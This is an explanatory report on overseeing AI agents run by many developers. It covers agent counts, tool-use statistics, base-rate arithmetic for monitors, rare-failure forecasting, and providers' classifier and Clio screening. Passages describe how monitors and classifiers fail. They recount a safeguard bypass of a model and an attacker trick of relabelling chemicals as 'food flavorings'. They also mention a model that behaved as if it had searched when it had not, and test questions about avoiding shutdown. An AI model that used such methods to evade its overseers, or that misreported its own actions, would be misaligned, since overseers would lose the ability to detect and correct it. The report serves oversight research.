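# Overseeing AI agents run by very many developers and users

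## Who stands behind an AI agent, and how many agents there are

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent can search for a flight, fill in the passenger's name and pay, whereas a chatbot answers questions about flights. Most agents in 2026 run on large language models, the same text-producing systems that power chatbots, and almost anyone can set one up, whether a bank, a two-person company or a teenager with a laptop. Overseeing agents therefore means overseeing systems that hundreds of thousands or millions of parties build, configure and run. People who have worked on the problem disagree about how to do this. Some would work through the companies that supply the models, while others would rely on identities and records for each agent, markets and private certifiers, liability for harm,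 or limits on what agents can access.

All of these proposals rest on assumptions about who does what when an agent acts. An ordinary purchase brings out most of them.

### One purchase and the parties behind it

Suppose a customer asks the booking assistant on a travel agency's website for a return flight to Lisbon in May for under 300 euros. The customer is the user, and also the principal, the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts. The agency is the deployer, because it operates the assistant and makes it available. The developer is the freelance programmer who built the assistant. She wrote its standing instructions (search these three airlines, never go over the customer's limit), connected the tools and set the permissions. The language model comes from a model provider, a company that runs the model and charges the agency for each use. The rest of the assistant's software runs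 on servers the agency rents from a compute provider. The model, instructions, tools and permissions together make up an agent service.

To buy a ticket, the assistant's software first sends the model provider the customer's request, the programmer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a short structured message, in effect an instruction to search for flights on certain dates. The software runs the search on an airline's site, adds the results to the earlier material and sends it all back to the model, which returns the next step. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent by this loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. After perhaps half a dozen rounds, the model returns an instruction to buy. If the programmer built in a pause, the customer sees the fare and confirms it. Otherwise, the software submits the card details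 and the airline issues a ticket.

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it ordinarily sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the customer) | Sets the goal and pays | The request, and whatever the assistant displays | Can refuse to confirm, or block the card |
| Deployer (the agency) | Operates the assistant | The request, every model reply and every tool result | Can halt this booking or withdraw the assistant |
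| Developer (the programmer) | Wrote the instructions and connected the tools | Often nothing after handing over the work | Can supply a corrected version, if the agency installs it |
| Model provider | Runs the model that produces each step | The text going in and the tool orders coming out, under the agency's account | Can refuse a request or close the agency's account |
| Site (the airline) | Sells the ticket | The searches and the order that reach it | Can reject the order or cancel the ticket |
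| Compute provider | Rents out the servers | Machine use and a billing account, usually not the contents | Can switch the servers off |

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper focuses on the deployer because whoever runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while whoever runs a site such as the airline's sees only what concerns their own service. A deployer may still choose not to keep what it sees, out of respect for its customers' privacy. The paper also counts a company that serves a bare model as a deployer. It helps to distinguish that company from the one running the agent, since the model provider may know the customer only as traffic on the agency's account, and learns whether the software carried out an order only if the result comes back in a later round.

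Suppose the assistant books March instead of May. The agency's records, if it kept any, would show whether the customer typed the wrong month or the model changed it. Only the airline can cancel the ticket, but the March order looks normal to it. The model provider could close the agency's account, but that would take the assistant away from every customer to stop one bad booking. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes information scattered in the same way at a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Even if the bank were willing to pay for complete records, the data would be spread across parties that do not share it.

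Some agents have fewer parties behind them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer and takes orders through WhatsApp, Slack and similar services. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) reviewed its design in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. They report that OpenClaw stores all data locally, has no central server between owner and agent, and works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others, or with a model on the same machine. An owner who writes the instructions and starts the program is developer, deployer and user at once. If she uses a commercial model, the model's provider still sees the traffic. If she downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, nobody else sees the whole purchase, and the airline may be the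 only other business able to notice anything wrong.

Chan and colleagues expected compute providers to help with some of these cases, since a user who runs vast numbers of agents on rented machines consumes enough resources for the provider to notice. Providers would not notice agents running on a user's own laptop. A user can also combine models from several companies into one agent, so that each company sees too little of the agent's activity to raise concern.

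### What it means to oversee an agent

Overseeing an agent involves three tasks: learning what happened, deciding whether it was wrong, and making someone answer for it or stop. In the Lisbon ticket case, someone has to find out that the assistant bought a March flight, judge whether the fault lay in the request, the instructions or the model, and get a refund or a fix. Different parties may do these tasks. For example, the customer might discover the mistake, a consumer tribunal might rule on it, and the agency might pay.

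Chan and colleagues use the term visibility for information about "where, why, how, and by whom" agents are used. Visibility helps most with learning what happened, and it also helps identify who should answer for it. It helps much less with judging whether the agent did something wrong. A regulator could have a perfect record of a purchase and still not know whether a non-refundable fare of 290 euros was a wrong choice for a customer who had asked for something "cheap but flexible". Chan and colleagues also distinguish visibility from explainability, which is whether anyone can understand why a system produced a given output. Investigators often do not need such an explanation. To get the customer's money back, it is enough to know that the assistant bought the wrong ticket and that the agency operated the assistant.

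They concentrated on agents in use and gave less attention to tests before release because two agents on the same underlying model can have different tools and instructions, and so can behave differently. A deployer or user can also retrain the model on new examples or connect it to outside services after the tests are over, so no test of the model by itself covers everything people will later attach to it.

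### A few large systems, or a great many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI was developing as an expanding collection of services, each doing a bounded task, including building more services. He thought society could get very general capabilities from the whole collection without anyone building a single system that pursued long-range goals of its own. This was an early alternative to the more obvious picture of a handful of powerful systems, each with a known owner, in which an inspector can list the companies, visit them and spend months on each system.

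The agent market of 2026 partly fits this picture. A great many services do different jobs, and AI systems help to build new ones. But a large share of these services use a few general models rather than the specialised parts Drexler had imagined, so the same model can power a spelling tutor and a currency trader. A program like OpenClaw also accepts whatever open-ended goal its owner types in.

The dispersed layer matters for oversight because it determines what an agent can do. According to Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency can turn into harmful action. If an assistant only reads timetables, an error-prone model can mislead a customer, but if the assistant also has a payment tool, the same error costs money. The person who adds that tool may be a programmer unknown to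 the model provider and to regulators.

### Accounts, instances, configurations and owners

The number of agents depends on what is counted as an agent. If 10,000 customers use the travel agency's assistant on one busy morning, and each booking agent starts two helper agents, one to look for hotels and one for trains, the agency has 30,000 running instances at the peak and perhaps none by midnight. It has a single configuration, meaning one set of instructions, tools and permissions. The instances act for 10,000 principals, and one company operates them all. An airline that sells to the agency through a single trade login would count one account.

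All of these totals are correct, but they serve different purposes. An inspector examining agents before use needs the number of configurations. Anyone monitoring agents while they work needs the number of instances or, better, the number of actions. A court needs the number of owners and operators, because those are the people and companies it can order to pay. The number of instances may be the hardest to obtain. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

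Moltbook shows how far the number of agents can exceed the number of people behind them. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post and comment and humans may only read. Within 72 hours the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security firm Wiz then examined the site and, within minutes, found a key in its public code that gave access to the entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

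Moltbook's headline number of agents was easy to inflate because the site did not limit the rate of registration. A few lines of code could create endless accounts, and Weidener and colleagues report that one researcher showed how a single agent could register hundreds of thousands. The site also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post under an agent's name by sending an ordinary web request.

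A later count, in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), found 120,811 distinct authors among Moltbook's public posts, collected over 40 days up to 9 March. That is about 8% of the registrations Moltbook had claimed by the end of January. It is probably closer to the number of accounts that ever did anything, though it excludes agents that only commented.

The figure of 17,000 owners may not show how many people were behind the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe registration as a single request that needs no credentials, after which a human confirms ownership by email and a post on X. An account could therefore exist before anyone had claimed it. If many of the 1.5 million accounts were unclaimed, few owners had close to the average of 88 agents. A few people may have created enormous batches, while most owners had one or two agents. The 17,000 figure also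 counts entries in a table of owners, and one person with two sets of email and X accounts could fill two of them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats the gap between accounts and people as a problem of attribution, which means tracing an action to an agent and the agent to its principal. That seems right. If a Moltbook account had published somebody's bank details, it would have been useful to know which person to call, and knowing that there were 1.5 million accounts would not have helped identify that person.

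Counts of OpenClaw itself have the same weakness. Weidener and colleagues report that it has more than 179,000 "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a star is a bookmark, and people can add one without ever running the program. They also cite the security company SecurityScorecard, which found over 15,200 OpenClaw control panels open to the internet because of a default setting. Those were real installations, but only the badly secured ones, so the total must be higher by an unknown margin.

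### What agents can do, and how much people use them

Nobody can simply count agents, so researchers study the traces they leave. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the tools available to agents. Most of the large AI companies support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish small programs, called MCP servers, that each offer an agent one or more tools. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from public sources, verified 19,388 of them and extracted 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help with reasoning and those that act, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human reviewers agreed with its sorting 81% of the time.

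Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. They made up only 36% of the tools that developers had published, and about half of published tools were still read-only. So the change was in what people chose to install, and Stein attributes it mainly to general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that could execute a payment grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

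Downloads measure use only roughly. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the servers, and had to treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The figures leave out tools that run remotely, and they may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. Srikumar and Nguyen present the rise from 27% to 65% as a share of the tools that agents use, which is a stronger claim than installation counts can support. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. More download data would not show how people use general-purpose tools. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a browser tool can be used to read the news or empty a bank account, and its download count is the same either way.

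Stein also found that 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 showed signs of help from an AI coding agent in their first month. By February 2026, the share was 62%. Stein counted only clearly labelled help, so the real share is probably larger. Building a tool for agents no longer takes much programming skill, so people well outside the software industry can now do it.

Model providers have better data on use, each for its own customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives the most recent figures. In June 2026, Codex, the company's agent for programming and other delegated work, produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among enterprise customers. Output is measured in tokens, which are fragments of text, and this inflates the agents' share because an agent working for an hour writes far more than a chatbot answering a question. Growth by profession may be more informative.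 From February, the number of weekly enterprise users of Codex multiplied by 108 in legal work and by 41 in both sales and recruiting, against 5 in engineering. Multiples that large usually start from very small numbers, but they do mean that lawyers and recruiters are now using agents. Use also differs between firms. According to OpenAI, the tenth of firms that use AI most generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

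The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a regular study of how people use Claude, reports a similar shift. A year earlier, most use was conversation. By June, sessions increasingly consisted of long-running agent tasks, and chat transcripts no longer captured everything people were doing. When people wrote a blog post or an article with Claude in a chat or in Cowork, its agent for office work, the median exchange ran to 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt, which removed 12 occasions when a person might have spotted a mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, but it still says that "we know surprisingly little" about how people use agents in the real world.

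Customer numbers give a sense of how many organisations could be running agents. OpenAI had one million business customers in December 2025, according to LeadDev's *OpenAI report* (2025). Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) reports that more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through the company's programming interface, and nearly 200 had passed a trillion. Heavy use is therefore concentrated among several thousand organisations, which a regulator could list. But customer numbers don't show how many agents there are. Many of the million customers may have run none, while some organisations now have thousands, according to IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026). Wong (2026), in *Who’s counting the agent army?*, warns that agents are multiplying faster than the controls to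 manage them. Providers' figures also leave out agents that run on downloaded models.

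## Why large numbers change the problem

When people call AI agents a problem of scale, they may mean the number of actions agents take, the number of people and companies responsible for them, the number of different configurations in use, or how quickly services appear and disappear. These distinctions matter because some of the difficulty would remain even if a few companies ran every agent.

If one company operated every booking assistant, it would hold all the records in one place, which would help. But the assistants would take just as many actions, and someone would still have to find the few wrong tickets among millions of right ones.

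Large operators also face many configurations, but they can manage them more easily. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May 2026 in Agent 365, its product for tracking them. This is a vendor's count, and it doesn't show how many of the agents do any work or differ much from one another. A company whose customers have set up a million different agents on its servers can list every one and remove a dangerous tool from all of them by changing its own software, but nobody can do that for a million agents on a million laptops.

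The biggest difference between the two situations is the number of responsible parties. A regulator can telephone five companies, but with a million developers it has to find each one's legal name and address, explain the rules, send a notice, wait for a reply and perhaps hear an appeal. Faster computers don't make appeals much cheaper to hear. Many of the developers also won't know that the rules apply to them.

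Speed is partly a problem for large operators too, since they may start and stop millions of instances in a day, but the company remains, with its records and its bank account. A service that one person set up over a weekend can disappear along with any trace of who ran it, even though its entry stays in a register. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, an open registry of agents kept on public blockchains. It classed 49.5% of the registrations as empty placeholders, often unreachable and created in batches. Another 47.0% came from templates and had complete descriptions, but hardly anyone touched them after registration. Only 0.9% looked like genuine, active agents.

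### A billion actions a day

A good monitor can fail when agents take very many actions, even if a single operator is in charge. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that examines agent activity and flags suspected misconduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million agents each take 100 actions a day, for a total of one billion. If one action in a million is harmful, such as a payment to the wrong account, there are 1,000 harmful actions a day. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions.

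The monitor therefore flags 990 of the 1,000 harmful actions. It also flags 0.1% of the roughly one billion harmless ones, or about a million, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, checking one day's flags takes about 83,000 hours. That would require about 10,400 people working eight hours every day.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for working out how likely something is once a piece of evidence has come in:

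share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful), d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags). When harm is this rare, f matters far more than d. Raising d from 99% to 100% would add ten correct flags a day and leave the number of false flags unchanged. For half of the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the 0.1% in the example. Real monitors may not reach even 0.1%.

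A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions, not that 99.9% of its flags are correct. Even with a rate that low, nearly every flag can be wrong. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI monitors, uses the same definition and warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who check them.

Computer security had this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving about ten records, so a detector has to find 2 bad events among 100,000. If it catches both and raises a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm for one in a thousand, the rate in the agent example, the office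 gets 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of its alarms are real.

One person could probably check a hundred alarms, but Axelsson doubted that they would bother. Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device that is wrong half the time, although he knew of no experiments on this in computer security.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so a monitor's flags are just as unreliable for one agent as for ten million. But with a single agent, the owner can do the checking. In the example, that owner gets a false flag about every ten days and spends an average of 30 seconds a day on reviews. Spreading the work across owners helps, since ten million of them could share reviews that would take a central office 10,400 people. However, each owner would wait about 27 years for the first real case, after roughly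 a thousand false ones, and by then would surely be dismissing flags without reading them. An owner who intended the harm would not report it either.

Overseers can also raise the base rate by having the monitor judge each agent's whole day instead of each action. The monitor would then have ten million items to judge. If its error rates stayed the same and each harmful action came from a different agent, it would produce about 11,000 flags, of which 9% would be right. The real gain would be smaller, because a day's record takes longer to read and offers more chances for a mistake. The company that operates an agent can compile this record, but the company that supplies the model often can't. Anthropic, for example, says it has no reliable way to group the separate requests it receives from customers' software into sessions.

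Another option is to examine only actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software, and about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If the same share held in the example and all 1,000 harmful actions were irreversible, the monitor would examine eight million actions and about 94 people could review its flags. Both assumptions are optimistic, and someone would also have to sort the irreversible actions from the rest without error. An agent can also do damage through a series of steps that each look easy to reverse.

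### Adding a second monitor

Suppose instead that a second monitor examines everything the first one flagged. It catches 95% of harmful actions and, like the first, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It passes on to the reviewers about 940 of the 990 real cases, but only about 1,000 of the million false flags. Nearly half of the remaining flags are right, and 20 people can check them all. However, about 60 harmful actions a day now escape, compared with 10 when the first monitor worked alone.

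The drop from 10,400 reviewers to 20 happens only if the two monitors err independently. The second monitor must be no more likely to flag a harmless action that the first one flagged than any other harmless action. This is hard to arrange because the first monitor's false flags are mostly odd-looking actions, such as a company moving all its savings to a new bank or a programmer deleting a year of old files. These will probably look odd to the second monitor too, especially if it uses the same underlying model or reads the same incomplete log.

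| Share of the first monitor's false flags that the second repeats | False flags left for people | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 114 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,050 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 5,200 |

Testing each monitor separately would not reveal this overlap. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless actions would get the same test scores whether they flagged the same actions or entirely different ones. A second check that uses different evidence may therefore help more than a more accurate monitor reading the same log. For a suspicious ticket, that evidence could be the airline's own record of the order or a phone call to the customer.

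### Measuring a fault and catching everyone who has it

All this work is necessary only to catch individual cases. Finding out how common a problem is takes much less.

Suppose that 1% of agent services store customers' card details in an unprotected file. The chance that 300 random inspections all miss the fault is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The total number of services makes almost no difference, because each inspection has a 1% chance of finding the fault whether there are ten thousand services or ten million. If each inspector can do 50 inspections a year, six inspectors can do all 300 in a year.

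Those 300 inspections would find about three services with the fault. If a million developers each run one service, 10,000 services have the fault, and nearly all of them would still be running. Finding every one requires inspecting all million services, which takes 20,000 inspectors. If the developers replace their services every three months, inspecting each version takes 80,000. Rarer faults take more inspections even to measure. If one service in 10,000 has a fault, the same 95% chance of finding a case requires about 30,000 inspections.

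Measurement can still lead to a remedy when many cases have the same cause, as with the exposed OpenClaw control panels. Random checks could have revealed the pattern, and one change to the default setting would protect every new installation without anyone having to identify the owners. But if 10,000 developers have each decided to cheat, checking the sample reveals that cheating is common and stops only three of them. A penalty large enough to make up for the small chance of an inspection may deter the rest.

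Random sampling also needs a list to draw from, and no complete list of agent services exists. An inspector who drew 300 entries from the ERC-8004 registry would expect to find about three genuine agents. A simple program could remove the dead entries first, but it could not add services that nobody had registered. A list of prominent agents cannot stand in for the whole population either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the most widely deployed agents in detail but acknowledges that smaller ones may follow different patterns.

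The inspector must also decide whether to sample services or actions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who build agents, 35 of whom gave user numbers. About 43% of their deployments had hundreds of users, while about 26% had between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. Sampling services at random gives a tool with 300 users the same chance of selection as one with a million, while sampling actions at random draws mostly from the busiest services. Anthropic sampled tool calls and notes that this overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row.

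Stein's data suggest that use of agent tools can be concentrated in a small share of them. Servers published by registered companies such as PayPal and Google offered under 5% of the tools in the collection but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Inspecting those servers would cover most of the use but miss thousands of obscure ones. Someone who wanted to avoid inspection would presumably choose an obscure server.

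### Rare failures and tests before release

Testing an agent before release is another form of sampling. If one action in a million is harmful, a test of 10,000 actions has about a 1% chance of including any harmful ones. At that rate, the agents in the example would take a thousand harmful actions on the first day of use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to work around this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get different replies. If a model refuses a request for a poison recipe 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a test that samples only one reply will almost certainly record a pass.

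If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Each term (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that one query gets a safe reply. Multiplying these terms together (∏) gives the chance that every reply is safe. If each of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 63%. With 10,000 queries, it is over 99.99%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

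Elicitation probabilities vary widely, and a few of the worst queries often account for most of the risk. A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to contain the worst query out of 100,000, so the researchers estimated how bad it would be. They took the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They then plotted each score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high, which is about one in 1,000 for the top score, two in 1,000 for the second, and so on. The highest scores tend to fall near a straight line on this plot, and extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query among 10,000 or 100,000. Hydrologists use similar reasoning to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

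To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This accuracy is useful for an event nobody has yet seen, but the average error in the main comparison was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

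Another of their experiments comes closer to agents with many developers. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Each prompt can stand for a different configuration. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points on the questions where forecasting matters most, those where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. These assistants only picked answers and used no tools, and the researchers caution that a model may behave differently without fixed options.

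The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. That may be reasonable for a company that runs one product and can test on last month's traffic, but it is much less so for a model that a million developers can connect to new tools after testing ends.

The forecast can be too low even when the test prompts closely match those in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, they randomly split 2,300 of these prompts into 250 for the test and the rest for deployment, and the forecast was still too low by a factor of about 60. They show mathematically that this can happen when the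 danger rises faster among the rarest prompts than the straight line predicts, or when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If common prompts contain no information about the rare kind, a better forecasting formula will not help, so they propose retraining the model to make its failures easier to predict.

Other researchers make rare failures more frequent during the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building an unsafe version of a model that produces harmful replies more readily, sampling from it, and then correcting the result to estimate how often the original would produce them. This needs far fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly. But it estimates the risk only for a query the tester already has, so the tester still has to guess what developers and users will ask.

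Large operators can use their own traffic to reduce the guesswork. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of what happened. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned replies in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.

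The study set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 30 in a million replies (0.003%), which is 30 times the rate of harm in the illustrative example. Williams and colleagues also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public chat records. Its average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Neither figure covers agents built by outside developers, because the ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, Codex and all traffic from customers' own software. A separate experiment used about 120,000 Codex sessions, but they came from OpenAI employees.

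## The view that oversight should run through the companies that supply the models

A million developers may be running agents on models from a few companies. Each company receives every request that agents send to the models it runs, and it can close an account or change a model for all its customers at once. Proponents argue that if these providers use this position well, a regulator needs to supervise only them. The authorities would not need to know about the freelance programmer who built the travel agency's assistant, because any dangerous request she sent to the model would go through the provider's controls first.

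The strongest argument for this view is probably that a supplier can fix a problem for every developer at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The work took less than three weeks, and no developer had to install anything. However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affects everyone who builds on Fable 5.

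Repairs are slower when the software runs on people's own machines. To fix OpenClaw's exposed control panels, for example, each existing owner has to change the setting or update the program.

### From sign-up to the first flag

Providers check customers most closely when those customers want the most dangerous tools. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two such programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In both, the provider verifies the customer's identity, monitors their activity and can withdraw access. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

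After sign-up, the provider screens the traffic. Running a capable classifier over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic uses a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one on whatever the first check flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain how the two work together in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

The cheap check is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

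score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations. The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The probe averages its score over recent words so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Running it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this job. The classifier reads the request and the reply together. Anthropic's older classifiers read them separately, and attackers got around them by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the request. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the user gets a refusal if it is too high.

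Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

A second monitor adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as the earlier arithmetic on false flags showed. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two ordinary classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers did. But reviewers spend most of their time on harmless exchanges that both stages wrongly flag, and the correlation doesn't tell us how common those are because it was measured on attempted attacks.

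### How the cost fell from 23% to about 1%

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, based on a random sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai. A provider that screens all its traffic with that overhead has to charge more or earn less.

Cunningham and colleagues put the new system's overhead at 3.5% of the older system's. If the older one added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives roughly 1%, "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus 4.0 is a large and expensive model, so the same classifier would probably add a bigger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

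The size of the drop in wrongful refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. But in their side-by-side comparison, Cunningham and colleagues list the older design at 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third.

The system held up well under attack. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They found one method that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight.

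All eight questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which are all that these classifiers look for. The 1% overhead is therefore for screening one family of harms, with a fairly recognisable vocabulary. The screen would not catch a flight booked for the wrong month or a payment sent to the wrong account. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the fall from 23% to 1% as a model for businesses that want to monitor their agents. The design may well transfer, but there is no reason to expect the overhead to stay the same, because an assistant that moves money can do harm without using any suspicious words.

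OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring agents takes more computing power than monitoring chatbots. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on cheaper hardware for this kind of screening, says OpenAI monitors every use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its principal's interests. OpenAI notes that this takes significant computing power. Another of its monitors, Safety Reasoner, also relies on small classifiers to choose what to examine, and OpenAI sometimes runs it in the background so that users don't have to wait. That is fine for a chatbot's answer, which the company can follow up later, but an agent may complete a payment before the monitor has finished checking it.

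### Patterns across accounts

Some abuse looks harmless in any single exchange. Asking for search keywords about garden furniture is fine, but if hundreds of accounts make the same request, one spammer may be behind all of them.

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns like this without staff reading millions of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard method uses these to sort the summaries into groups. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description. Analysts can then browse the groups on a map without knowing in advance what they are looking for, and can colour the map by size, growth or how often the safety classifiers flagged something.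 In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

For research, Anthropic discards small groups and has a model remove any group whose description contains private information. For safety investigations it skips both steps, and a few authorised employees can trace a group back to its accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases that ended with Anthropic removing accounts. In one, a network produced search-engine spam, much like the garden furniture example. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and in the third, customers were reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the accounts by hand each time, and the company did not close any account based only on Clio's groupings.

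Clio also helped Anthropic check its classifiers. The classifiers had been flagging people who wanted help with a CV, and Dungeons & Dragons players who entered their monsters' fighting strength. They had caught only 60% of a group of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

Clio is designed to find behaviour that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". A classifier can catch a single case, but only if somebody has trained it on that kind of harm. Both can therefore miss a new kind of harmful act that happens only once.

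How well Clio covers agent services is also uncertain. The published cases come from the consumer chat service. Anthropic also runs safety investigations on part of the traffic from customers' own software, but it excludes some accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data. Some of the largest users of agents may be among these organisations.

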